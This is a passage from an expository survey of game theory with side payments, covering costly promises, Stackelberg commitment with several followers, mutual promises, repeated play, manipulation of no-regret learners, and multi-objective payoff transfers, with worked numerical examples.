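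Promises that the leader never has to fulfil can also hurt the players. Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011), in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*, describe two bank robbers who would normally testify against each other and serve three years each. Either could instead make a full confession, which would convict both and get them four years each. A police chief promises to take two years off a robber's sentence if he confesses while his partner testifies, and to let him go free with a share of the loot if he confesses while his partner stays silent. Confessing is now the dominant action, so both confess. The chief promised nothing for that case, so they serve the full four years each.

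The promiser also needs to know the players' payoffs. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, a player gets 0 from Up and 7 from Down in one situation, and 5 from Up and 4 from Down in another. He knows which situation he is in, but the promiser sees only his action. To get Up in the first situation, she must promise at least 7 more for Up than for Down, and to get Down in the second, she must promise at least 1 more for Down than for Up. No promise does both, however large.

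### A faulty proof and its replacements

Finding the cheapest promises is harder when the promiser would accept any of several outcomes. Monderer and Tennenholtz offered a proof that this problem is NP-hard even with two players. They translated each logical formula into a game, intending that promises costing at most 2 would exist only if the formula's variables could be set to make it true.

Eidenbenz and colleagues found an error in the proof. Such promises also exist for some formulas that no assignment can make true, so solving the payment problem would not show whether a formula can be made true.

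Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016) gave new proofs in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation*. One uses a game with six players. Another uses only two, but it counts an action as dominated if a mixture of other actions beats it. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) then proved in *Game Implementation* that the original two-player problem is NP-hard, even for a promiser who is unwilling to pay anything. They attribute the difficulty to her having to choose, for every unwanted action, which wanted action should dominate it.

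Monderer and Tennenholtz also proposed an efficient method for a stricter version, in which every wanted action must remain undominated. Eidenbenz and colleagues showed that the method can return needlessly expensive promises, and Chen and colleagues proved that the stricter version is NP-hard too.

### When the promiser plays the game herself

In 2010, Anderson, Shoham and Altman made the promiser one of the players and called the problem internal implementation. This promiser has no fixed target outcome. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe it, she looks for promises that raise the payoff she can guarantee herself with a single action, whichever undominated actions the other players choose.

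Suppose the first player in the game with two providers can make promises to the second. Without promises, she can secure 3 by choosing Fast. Promising him 4 if both choose Slow makes Slow his dominant action. She can then choose Fast, get 6 and pay nothing. The promise gets her the same result as a commitment to Fast would have.

Her promise also changes her own incentives, which an outsider's would not. If both chose Slow, she would now get −2 instead of 2. A player can therefore bind herself not to take an action by promising to pay others if she does.

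### One leader and several followers

Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that several followers respond to the leader's commitment by playing a Nash equilibrium, and that they choose the one best for the leader if there is more than one. This is stronger than assuming only that they avoid dominated actions. In the game with two providers, an outsider who made Sauerberg and Oesterheld's assumption would not need to make promises.

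With one follower, the leader could compute her best commitment efficiently. With more, it depends on how the followers respond:

| Followers | Leader commits to one action | Leader commits to a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more, playing a Nash equilibrium | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Two, committing in turn after her | One linear program per outcome | NP-hard |
| Any number, given private recommendations | One linear program per leader action | One linear program |

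The result in the top row holds even with only two followers and a leader who has a single action. The difficulty comes from equilibria in which the followers mix. If the leader wanted one definite outcome, she could use the formula above to calculate the payment needed for each cell, then compare the cells.

The proof starts from a network whose points form two groups, with links only between the groups. It is hard to find k points in each group so that every chosen point is linked to every chosen point in the other group. Sauerberg and Oesterheld turn the network into a game in which each follower picks a point from his own group. Both gain by picking linked points, but a follower who picks any single point with a probability above 1/k lets the other exploit him. The leader gets a high payoff only if both followers can spread their choices over k points that are all linked to the other's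 k points. A method for computing her best commitment would therefore solve the network problem.

In the middle row, the leader commits first, then the second player commits to an action and payments of his own, and the third player moves last. The leader can use a promise to the third player as a threat against the second. Suppose she wants the second player to work, but working is worth 0 to him and resting is worth 3. The third player can spoil his rest, reducing its value to 0, but loses 1 by doing so. The leader promises to pay the third player 5 if he spoils the second player's rest. The second player would have to offer the third player 4 to prevent this, which is more than the rest is worth to him. He therefore works without being paid, and the leader doesn't have to pay the 5.

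A promise could never make a single follower worse off, because he could ignore it. Here a promise to someone else can hurt the second player, who can't ignore it, so it can serve as a threat. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that with such threats, the problem for each outcome reduces to a small linear program whose unknowns are the payments the players actually make. They leave the case of more than three players open.

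If the players can commit to mixtures in turn, the problem becomes computationally hard. The proof uses the problem of choosing half the points in a network so that every link touches at least one chosen point. The first two players share payoffs and do well only if one mixes evenly over such a half and the other over the remaining points. If they leave any link untouched, the third player has an action that exploits it.

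In the bottom row, the leader draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows. She tells each follower only his own part, pays him for following the recommendation, and plays her own part. The unknowns in her linear program are the probability of each combination and the payment for each recommendation. The constraints ensure that no follower can do better by deviating from his recommendation. This problem is easier to solve than the Nash case because she chooses the joint probabilities directly. When followers mix independently, the probability of each outcome is a product of their separate probabilities, and a linear program can't handle products of unknowns.

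### When both players can make promises

Letting every player make payments might improve an outcome more than letting only the leader pay. Economists associate this idea with Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people who can bargain at no cost will agree on an efficient outcome. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version 2005) tests the idea in a two-stage model. The players first simultaneously announce binding promises to pay each other, and each promise can depend on every player's actions. They then play the game.

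In their example, each of two people can spend 5 to provide one unit of a public good. Each person values the first unit at 4 and a second at 3.

| | Contribute | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Don't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, neither player contributes. If each promises a payment of 2 to the other for contributing, both contribute. The total payoff is then 4, the highest in the table, which so far supports Coase's argument.

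But the row player can do better with a different promise. Suppose the column player still offers her 2 for contributing, and she now offers him 1.01 for every unit that either of them contributes, including her own:

| | Contribute | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 1.98, 2.02 | −0.01, 3.01 |
| **Don't** | 2.99, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

She offers to pay him if she contributes, which would return about half the reward he offered her. Contributing is then no longer worthwhile for her. He can see this, so he contributes alone, because a payoff of 0.01 is better than nothing. She gets 2.99 instead of 2, and the total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

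Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most she could get if she were the only one who could make promises. They proved that in a two-player game, an outcome can result from definite promises, rather than randomly chosen ones, only if both players get at least their solo payoffs. A player who was getting less could promise to return everything the other had promised her, and add the promises she would have made alone. In this game each player's solo payoff is 3, which makes 6 together, but no outcome gives the players more than 4 in total. The players therefore choose their promises at random in every equilibrium, and these equilibria are inefficient.

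The row player would also earn the solo payoff of 3 as a leader, by committing not to contribute and paying the column player 1 to contribute. Both players want to lead, much as both producers did in von Stackelberg's duopoly, and each can use the promises to try to do so.

Promises can even destroy an efficient equilibrium that the players already had. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with a version of the game of Chicken:

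| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The total payoff is highest, at 3, when the row player swerves and the column player goes straight. She then gets 1 and he gets 2. But if she promises to pay him 20 when this happens, that outcome would leave her with −19. Going straight becomes her dominant action, so he swerves. She gets 2, he gets 0, and she never has to pay the 20.

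Side payments don't always make outcomes worse. Jackson and Wilkie found that if two players get 2 each when both choose A and 1 each when both choose B, only the better equilibrium survives. They also report results closer to efficiency with three or more players.

### Restricting what players can promise

Earlier economists had found that promises do lead to efficient contributions, but they allowed players to pay only in proportion to what others contributed. That rule excludes the row player's offer to pay for her own contribution. Jackson and Wilkie point out that the excluded offers are just as simple as the permitted ones, and that donors do promise to match "any contributions". Someone would therefore have to enforce the restriction.

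Another solution is to let every player cancel all the promises after hearing them. Geffner and colleagues use this game:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Without payments, both play A and get nothing. The outcome (B, B) is worth 7 in total, but the column player gets −3 there, so he needs compensation. If the row player can promise any payment she likes, 1 is enough to make (B, B) an equilibrium, because he gets −2 from playing A when she plays B. He would then end up with −2, less than the 0 he gets without payments. If he can cancel her promise and return to (A, A), she has to offer him more than 3. A promise of 6, for instance, would give her 4 and him 3.

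Players can't usually cancel each other's contracts, so Geffner and colleagues propose that they make promises in small steps. In each round, a player can promise to pay other players or destroy money, up to a fixed amount for each outcome. Each promise is binding as soon as it is made. After each round the players vote, and they hold another only if everyone agrees. Otherwise they play the game with the promises made so far.

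In the example, promises are limited to 1 per round. The row player promises 1 for (B, B) in each of six rounds, which raises the column player's payoff there from −3 to 3 and lowers hers from 10 to 4. Both players then stop making promises and play B. If she stops early to keep more, he plays A, and so does she. This threat works because a player who deviates alone from (A, A) loses 2, and one round of promises is too small to change that. With unlimited promises, she could remove the threat in a single move.

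They proved that the method works in any finite game with a fallback equilibrium that shifts only slightly when payoffs change slightly. For a small enough limit, the players can reach the highest total payoff and divide it in any way that gives everyone more than the fallback. The method can fail if the fallback is more sensitive than that. In one of their games, both players get 5 at an equilibrium that depends on a tie. However low the limit, one player can break the tie in the first round and then stop, which moves play to an outcome worth 9 to her and 2 to the other.

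The proof shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but the players might settle on a worse one. Geffner and colleagues argue that it can't be much worse than the original equilibrium, since any player can end the process after the first round. A lower limit makes the fallback safer but requires more rounds.

### Guarantees and tips for advice

The order in which players make promises can matter too. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies a sender who learns the state of the world and advises a receiver, who then acts. For example, a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is sound can promise a refund if it proves defective. A customer can promise a technician a tip for a successful repair. The players make these promises before the sender learns the state, and they can verify the state afterwards. They can also promise to destroy money.

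| Who promises first | Total payoff in the worst equilibrium | Is there an efficient equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | Can be lower than without promises | Not always |
| Sender | Equal to the best total from a fixed action | Not always |
| Receiver | Can be lower than without promises | Always |

The following example shows how simultaneous promises can do harm. The two states are equally likely, and each cell gives the sender's payoff first.

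| State | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

The sender always wants action 0, so her advice is worthless. The receiver takes action 0 anyway, and the average total is 6. Suppose she promises to destroy 5, and he promises to destroy 12, if he takes action 0 in state R. Both then prefer action 1 in that state, so she gives honest advice and he follows it. Neither destroys anything, but the average total falls to 5, with 2 for her and 3 for him.

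Neither player gains by withdrawing a promise if the receiver would then ignore the advice. If he withdrew his, he would get at most 2. If she withdrew hers, his promise would still make action 0 too risky for him, so he would take action 1 and she would get 0. Paying him to take action 0 regardless would cost her 5 on average, more than the 4 it would earn her.

If the sender promises first, she can secure the total of 6 by paying the receiver to take the best fixed action. He can't undermine this with a simultaneous promise. But a fixed action doesn't use her information about the state, which can lower the total. In another of Geffner's examples, the players want opposite actions in each of two equally likely states, and the sender's preferred action changes with the state. She gets 3 when he takes her preferred action, and he gets 2 when he takes his own. A fixed action gives an average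 total of 2.5, while the total would be 3 if he always took her preferred action. Neither simultaneous promises nor sender-first promises can raise the total above 2.5.

If the receiver promises first, the two players can reach a total of 3. He can commit to destroying money in outcomes the plan avoids, which makes it too expensive for the sender to pay him for a fixed action instead. They can divide the total in any way that gives her at least 1.5 and him at least 1, which is what they would have received from a fixed action.

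## Repeated play when the payoffs are known

A leader who plays the same follower repeatedly can make her later actions depend on his earlier ones. If he refuses what she wants in one round, she can punish him in a later one. This threat can replace some or all of the payoff she would otherwise give up to change his response, even if she already knows his payoffs and has nothing to learn from his choices.

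### Punishing instead of paying

In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −8, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −10. In a single round, the leader could get at most −2, because she had to give up part of her own payoff to get the follower to cooperate. Here the two players repeat the game forever, and each cares only about the long-run average payoff.

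The leader commits to defecting in seven rounds out of every nine, and to cooperating in the other two, as long as the follower always cooperates. If he defects even once, she will defect in every round from then on. Cooperating throughout gives him an average of

2/9 × (−1) + 7/9 × (−10) = −8.

If the follower defects, he gains in that round but can get at most −8 in each later round. The gain from one round doesn't affect his average over infinitely many rounds, so he is indifferent between defecting and cooperating, and under the strong convention he cooperates. The leader gets −1 in two rounds out of nine and 0 in the rest, so she averages −2/9 without giving the follower any of her payoff.

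She can break the tie at little loss to herself by defecting slightly less often. If she defects in 77 per cent of rounds, he averages −7.93 and she averages −0.23. Defecting more often and compensating him for it would not help her, because each extra percentage point of defection raises her average payoff by 0.01 and lowers his by 0.09.

The follower does worse in the repeated game. He got 0 in Gupta and Schewe's solution to the single game, but in the repeated game defecting earns him only −8 in the long run, so the leader can keep him from defecting by matching a much lower payoff.

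The threat works only if he cares about later rounds. Suppose that he values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, with δ between 0 and 1. In each round the leader defects with probability q and pays him c if he cooperates. He cooperates if

−1 − 9q + c ≥ (1 − δ)(−8q) + δ(−8).

The left side is his average payoff from cooperating forever. The right side combines his payoff from one round of defection with his payoff under the punishment that follows. The table shows her best plan of this kind.

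| δ | Probability that she defects | Payment per round | Her average | His average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 | −1.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.40 | −6.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0 | −0.24 | −7.80 |
| Close to 1 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.22 | −8 |

When δ = 0, the follower is myopic and the leader faces the same problem as in the single game. As the follower becomes more patient, the leader can rely more on the threat and pay him less. Once δ passes 1/8, she pays him nothing, and further increases in δ let her use the threat to defect against him more often.

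The punishment would also hurt the leader, who would get −8 a round instead of −2/9, so she has to commit to it, as with the rules in the section on reverse Stackelberg games. But this threat is easier to believe than most, because once both players expect permanent defection, neither gains by doing anything else.

### When she can only withhold the payment

The travel agent has no way to punish her customer. If he books a flight every month, he can choose Ryan Air each time, whatever she threatens. She therefore still has to give him an average of 30 dollars per booking to sell him Air India, as in a single sale. She could replace the monthly discounts with a 360-dollar refund after every twelfth booking, but she can't reduce the total.

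Repetition can still make her promise more believable. If she withheld the discount after he booked, she would gain 30 dollars once. He could then fly Ryan Air from that month on, which would cost her 65 dollars on every later booking.

### Incentive equilibria in mean-payoff games

Gupta, Deepak and colleagues (2015), in *Incentive Stackelberg Mean-payoff Games*, combined punishment and payment in a general model of endless play. The players move a token along arrows between points. Each point belongs to one player, who chooses the next arrow whenever the token is there. Each arrow the token follows gives each player a reward, and a player's payoff is the long-run average of these rewards.

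The leader proposes a strategy for every player and promises the followers nonnegative payments, which are subtracted from her own average payoff. Her proposal is stable if no follower can gain by departing from it alone. If a follower departs, all the other players, including the leader, disregard their own payoffs and try to keep his average payoff as low as possible. The leader promises the other followers large rewards for doing this, but she never pays them because nobody departs from a stable proposal.

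Each time a follower moves, there is a maximum average reward he could still secure against such a coalition. If the highest of these amounts along the proposed route exceeds his average reward from the route, the leader has to pay him the difference. In the repeated dilemma both amounts are −8, so she pays nothing. The travel agent's customer could secure 200 but gets an average of 170 from the route, so the leader has to pay 30.

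An example from the article has two followers:

| | Leader | First follower | Second follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Commitment without payments | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Commitment with payments | 8 | 1 | −9 |

With payments, the leader collects 9 per step and gives 1 of it to the first follower, who could have secured 1 by sending the token elsewhere. The second follower's losses fund both gains. The three payoffs add up to zero in every row, so paying creates no joint gain. The power to pay was useless to the leader in a two-player game with constant total payoffs, but with a third player she can pay one follower to help her against the other.

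Finding the leader's best proposal requires choosing which points the token visits and which of those it keeps returning to. A linear program then gives the best frequencies and payments. Gupta and colleagues proved that deciding whether the leader can get at least a given amount is NP-complete when the number of players can vary. When that number is fixed, the problem is in the same complexity class as the simpler problem of finding the value of a two-player zero-sum game of this kind. They excluded randomised strategies because allowing them makes the corresponding problem without payments undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

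### Followers who learn from experience

So far the follower has worked out his best response in advance. Many real followers instead adjust to what has paid well in the past, and some are literally algorithms, such as the software that sets prices for sellers on Amazon or Airbnb. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews two ways of measuring how well such a follower has done:

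- **External regret** is how much more he would have earned by playing the best single action in every round.
- **Swap regret** considers each action he used separately. It adds up how much more he would have earned by replacing that action, in all the rounds where he used it, with the best alternative for those rounds.

A learning rule has no external regret if its average external regret per round tends to zero no matter how the leader plays. No swap regret is defined the same way and is a stricter requirement.

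Both measures hold the leader's moves fixed, ignoring that she might have reacted to different choices. The threat in the repeated dilemma therefore does not deter a follower with no external regret. Whenever he cooperates, defecting would have earned him 1 or 2 more against the move she made, so without payment he ends up defecting in almost every round. To get him to cooperate, she has to pay him those amounts, and her average falls back to about −2.

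In other games, a follower with no external regret can be easy to exploit. Hartline explains this with a game like the following one:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's best mixed commitment gives her a payoff of 0. She would like to get 2 from (Down, Right), but if the follower expected her to play Down often enough for her to benefit, the follower would choose Middle.

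Suppose instead that the follower plays whichever action would have earned him the most so far, and that the leader plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. After the first half, his running totals for Left, Middle and Right are 50, −500 and 0, so he is playing Left. Once she switches, Left's total falls by 1 per round and reaches Right's after 50 rounds. He then plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, because Middle's total doesn't get back to 0 until the last round. The leader earns 900 in total, or 0.9 per round.

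The follower ends with a total of about 0, and no single action would have given him more, so he has no external regret. But Middle would have earned him 1 in each of the 450 rounds in which he played Right, so his swap regret is 450.

A leader can't exploit a follower who has no swap regret. Take all the rounds in which he plays some action b. The frequencies of the leader's actions in those rounds form a mixed strategy. Since he has no swap regret, b must be almost a best response to that strategy, so in those rounds she can't average much more than she would by committing to it. This is true of each of his actions, so her overall average can't be much more than her best commitment payoff, known as her Stackelberg value. The argument also works for a leader who can pay the follower, if we average her payments along with her actions. Her limit is then her incentive equilibrium payoff.

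The protection from having no swap regret holds only in the long run, and the leader may gain a good deal before then. In one of Hartline's examples, the leader's Stackelberg value is 0, but a follower with an average regret of r can let her earn r/ε per round, where ε is the small amount he gains from his better action. If ε is 0.01, a regret of 0.005 per round can earn her 0.5 per round. The protection also covers only finite games in which both players know the payoffs. Hartline notes that followers need to satisfy stronger conditions if they have private information or the game has several stages.

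*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) showed that the leader can get about her Stackelberg value or more from any follower with no external regret, as long as he has no weakly dominated action. She adjusts her mixture slightly so that the response she wants is strictly best for him. A leader who can pay doesn't need this condition, because a small payment can also make that response strictly best. The guarantee fails with two learning followers, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game where the leader gets strictly less than her Stackelberg value.

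### Rewarding him first and exploiting him later

A leader who can only pay the follower can use the same method. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a follower who chooses how hard to work on a project. A success is worth 1 to the leader, who sees only whether the project succeeds.

| Effort | Cost to him | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
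| None | 0 | 0 |
| Some | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

If the leader offers the same payment for success in every round, she can get at most 1/3 per round. She gets this by offering either 1/3, which induces some effort, or 2/3, which induces full effort.

The leader earns more by offering slightly over 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing for the second half. The follower makes full effort while she pays. When she stops, effort still looks worthwhile to him because of his past earnings. Full effort now loses him 1/2 per round, so he switches to some effort, which loses him only 1/6. The advantage that some effort built up over doing nothing in the first half runs out exactly at the end of the game. The leader gets 1/3 per round in the first half and 1/2 in the second, an average of 5/12, while the follower's total earnings fall back to about zero.

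The plan depends on the leader knowing when the game will end. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that her advantage over a constant offer shrinks as she becomes less certain of the number of rounds, and that it disappears against a follower with no swap regret. In some games, the leader's best plan leaves both players better off than the best constant offer would.

Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, studied a follower who sees only the payoff of the action he takes and chooses actions by the UCB (upper confidence bound) rule. Each round, he plays the action with the highest score, which is its average payoff so far plus a bonus of k√(ln t / N), where t is the round, N is the number of times he has tried the action, and k is a constant. The bonus makes him return to actions he has rarely tried.

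The leader first makes one action pay him well, and then switches to a strategy against which that action is good for her but no longer best for him. If he stays with it for Δ rounds after a preparation of τ rounds, she beats her Stackelberg value V over the whole game when

Δ(L − V) > τ(V − H).

Here L is what the leader earns per round while the follower is trapped, and H is the least she can earn per round while attracting him. Once he escapes, she must return to her ordinary best commitment.

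In their simulations, this strategy did worse on average than ordinary commitment in random games with ten actions per player, and slightly better in games between guards and attackers. In a game built to satisfy their conditions, it gained the leader about 0.28 per round over 200,000 rounds. A follower who checked for sudden changes in his payoffs escaped the manipulation after three rounds, and the attempt left the leader slightly worse off.

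The conditions also require a follower who explores very little. In the procedure, he tries each alternative only once before the leader starts to attract him. After 200,000 rounds, the exploration bonus on an alternative tried once is about 3.5 times the constant k. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so he would try it again unless k were below about 0.29. The standard version of the rule uses k = √2, or about 1.41.

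### Steering with payments that shrink

An outsider can often move several learning players to a better equilibrium with payments that become negligible on average. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) built on Monderer and Tennenholtz's idea of promising payments that nobody ends up collecting. Zhang and colleagues considered players with payoffs between 0 and 1 and no external regret, and their target was a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

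The outsider promises each player a small amount α whenever he plays his part, plus 1 if he does so while someone else does not. His part is then better than any other action by at least α, whatever the others do. Each departure therefore adds at least α to his regret, so a player whose total regret after T rounds is at most R departs at most R/α times. With two players, the average payment to each is at most

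α + R/(αT).

Raising α gives the players more reason to comply but increases what the outsider pays when they do. The best choice is α = √(R/T). If R is √T, each player receives at most 0.2 per round on average over 10,000 rounds, and at most 0.02 over 100 million.

The total still grows, from 2,000 to 2 million per player in this example. Zhang and colleagues proved that no fixed total budget is enough for every game. In their counterexample, two players have settled on the worse of two equilibria. To move them away from it in any round, the outsider has to offer payments that let them collect more than 1/2 between them. The players can collect these payments until the budget runs out and then return to the worse equilibrium, with too little regret to count against them.

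The average payment can approach zero only because the target is already an equilibrium. To get two learners to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the outsider would have to pay each of them 1 in every round, since each would otherwise regret not defecting.

Steering is also harder in games with several stages if the outsider sees only the moves the players actually make. Zhang and colleagues showed that no fixed cap on single payments is enough for every such game, but that the average payment can still approach zero if the cap rises slowly with the number of rounds. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) shows that the average payment can approach zero even when the outsider starts without knowing the players' payoffs. But in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025), the outsider commits to her signals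 and payments before she sees the state of the world, and she must keep paying a constant amount to guarantee success in every game.

### Changing the payoffs in order to win

So far, the leader has wanted a high payoff for herself. In *Playing Coopetitive Polymatrix Games with Small Manipulation Cost* (Mahesh, Bishop and colleagues, 2021), one of three players, the manipulator, wants to win, meaning that her long-run average payoff, after her costs, is at least as high as each opponent's. Each pair of players has its own payoff matrix, and a player's payoff is the sum of what they earn against the other two. The manipulator can change what her opponents earn against her, but not what they earn against each other.

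The leader commits to one action and raises or lowers entries in her two opponents' payoff matrices until each opponent has an action that is always best for him. In each round she gives up an amount equal to the largest change she makes to any entry of one opponent's matrix plus the largest change she makes to any entry of the other's, whether or not the players' actions select those entries. She needs to assume only that the opponents eventually learn to play such an action.

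Mahesh and colleagues give no single bound, for all games, on how much payoff the manipulator gives up. The amount depends on how strongly her opponents prefer other actions. An efficient algorithm can find the winning plan of this kind with which she gives up the least, if one exists. In one game, three players choose places around a clock face, and each earns the sum of the distances to the other two. The manipulator stays at 12 o'clock and makes a tiny change to the payoffs that leads both opponents to choose 6 o'clock, which was already one of their best positions. She earns almost the maximum of 12, and they earn about 6 each.

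In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the manipulating player earns 10 by defecting against two cooperators. To make both opponents cooperate, she rewards each of them by about 1.5 for cooperating and fines them about 1.5 for defecting. The rewards cost her about 3 in total, so she keeps about 7 while they get about 4.5 each. If she could only pay them, she would have to give each of them 3, leaving her with 4 and them with 6 each. She would then lose the contest, even though she would earn twice what she gets when everyone defects.

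A manipulator who cares only about winning may also give up most of her own payoff. In another of their games, three friends choose which event to attend. By giving up about 0.5, the manipulator can bring the other two to her favourite event and earn 5.5, while they earn about 3.5 and 3. She can also win by spending almost 5 on fines that hold both opponents to about 1, but this leaves her with only about 1.

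## Payoffs with several objectives

So far, whatever the leader gave up was worth the same amount to the follower. But people also compensate each other with goods, time and favours, which they may value differently. Suppose that each outcome of a game gives both players some apples and some bananas, and that the leader prefers bananas while the follower prefers apples. An apple that she gives him is then worth more to him than to her.

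In a game with several objectives, each player's payoff is a vector with one number for each objective. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) traces such games to work by Blackwell in 1956. To compare two vectors, a player needs a utility function, which turns each vector into a single number. The simplest is linear. It multiplies each number in the payoff by the matching entry in the player's weight vector, whose entries sum to one, and adds the results. With weights of 0.4 for apples and 0.6 for bananas, an apple and two bananas are worth 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6.

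### The optimal manipulation problem

Srisawad and colleagues extended payoff manipulation to these games. The leader still commits to an action a and names a response b, but she now promises an amount c_d of each objective d. Let x_d and y_d be the amounts of objective d that she and the follower receive at (a, b) before any payment, and let w_d and v_d be their weights. As before, g(a) is the follower's guaranteed payoff, now measured in utility. The leader chooses a, b and the payments so as to

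maximise Σ w_d (x_d − c_d)

subject to Σ v_d (y_d + c_d) ≥ g(a).

The constraint requires b, with the payment, to be at least as good for the follower as his best response without the payment. The leader needs to know his weights to solve this problem, although in practice she may have to infer them from his choices.

Srisawad and colleagues consider two limits on what she can pay:

- **Any non-negative amount:** c_d ≥ 0 for every objective. She can pay more of an objective than the outcome gives her, for instance from savings.
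- **No more than she receives:** 0 ≤ c_d ≤ x_d for every objective. She has to pay out of what the outcome gives her.

The leader cannot take anything from the follower under either limit. Contract theorists call this restriction limited liability, as *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains.

### Paying in the cheapest objective

Suppose first that the leader can pay any non-negative amount. Let s be the follower's shortfall, the utility he would lose by playing b without a payment. One unit of objective d costs her w_d and is worth v_d to him. To raise his utility by 1, she has to give him 1/v_d units, which costs her

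w_d / v_d.

She should therefore transfer payoff in the objective where this ratio is smallest, which is also where his weight is largest relative to hers. If r is the smallest ratio, the transfer lowers her utility by r × s. Splitting it between objectives can't reduce this loss, because every part of the transfer lowers her utility by at least r per unit of utility he gains.

The ratio r is never more than 1, because each player's weights sum to 1 and so hers can't all be larger than his. If their weights differ, at least one of hers is smaller than his, and r is below 1.

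Whatever their tastes, the leader can transfer utility one for one by giving the follower one unit of every objective, which lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 1. When their tastes differ, she can give up less for the same gain to him by transferring only the objective he values most relative to how much she values it. When their tastes are the same, r is 1 and she gives up as much as she would with a single objective. Changing the units of an objective, such as counting apples by the dozen, would change r but not which objective she should use.

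Srisawad and colleagues proved that some optimal payment uses at most one objective. With a and b fixed, the leader's problem is a linear program, so one of its solutions lies at a corner of the set of allowed payments. Each corner is either zero payment or a payment in a single objective. The ratio determines which objective the leader should use, which their result does not specify.

The same ratio appears in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011), where two players take turns proposing how to divide several items. The proposer has to offer the other player as much as that player could get by waiting. The proposer gives up the least of its own payoff by conceding first on the item with the lowest ratio of its own weight to the other player's.

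In one of the article's examples, the proposer's weights on three items are 1, 2 and 3, the other player's are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the other player must get 0.875 of utility. If they settle the third item separately from the first two, the proposer gives up three quarters of the first item and half of the third, and keeps 3.75. If they settle everything together, the proposer gives up 0.875 of the first item and keeps 5.125. A leader should likewise compensate the follower for his total loss of utility, not for his loss in each objective.

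### An example with two objectives

Srisawad and colleagues designed the following game to test ways of learning a follower's weights. Each cell lists the leader's payoff vector first and the follower's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | (1, 1); (1, 1) | (1.6, 1.2); (0.8, 0.2) |
| **Down** | (0.1, 0.1); (1, 1) | (2.4, 1); (0.8, 0.2) |

The leader's weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the follower's are 0.8 and 0.2. Their utilities are therefore:

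| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 1.36, 0.68 |
| **Down** | 0.1, 1 | 1.56, 0.68 |

Without a payment, the follower plays Left in either row, so the leader commits to Up and gets 1. To make the follower play Right, she has to cover the difference between his payoffs from Left and Right, which is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. The ratio of her weight to his is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for the first objective and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for the second. The table compares four ways of covering the difference.

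| What she pays | Cost to her | She keeps with Up | She keeps with Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 of the first objective | 0.16 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 0.32 of each objective | 0.32 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| What he loses in each: 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1.6 of the second objective | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The leader's best option is to commit to Down and give the follower 0.4 of the first objective, which leaves her with 1.4. Giving him only some of the second objective would leave her with less than giving him nothing. The follower ends up with (1.2, 0.2), which is worth 1 to him, the same as his guaranteed payoff.

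The leader would also gain from a two-way exchange. After her payment, the follower still has 0.2 of the second objective, which is worth 0.04 to him and 0.12 to her. If she took it and gave him another 0.05 of the first objective, which is worth 0.02 to her, her payoff would rise to 1.5 and his would stay at 1. But she can't take anything from him under either limit.

### When the follower's payoff counts for less

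With a single objective, the leader bought the response with the largest joint payoff. If she can pay any non-negative amount of several objectives, she is left with

u_L(a, b) + r u_F(a, b) − r g(a).

This is the earlier formula with the follower's payoffs multiplied by r. The leader now gains from inducing a response whenever it raises her payoff by more than r times what the follower loses. If r is 0.5, she will induce a response that raises her payoff by 0.6 and lowers his by 1, although it reduces their joint payoff before the transfer. The transfer makes up for this reduction because the 0.5 she gives up is worth 1 to him.

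Weakening the follower's position, as the leader did in the duopoly, also gains her less, because each unit he loses now saves her only r units of payment instead of one.

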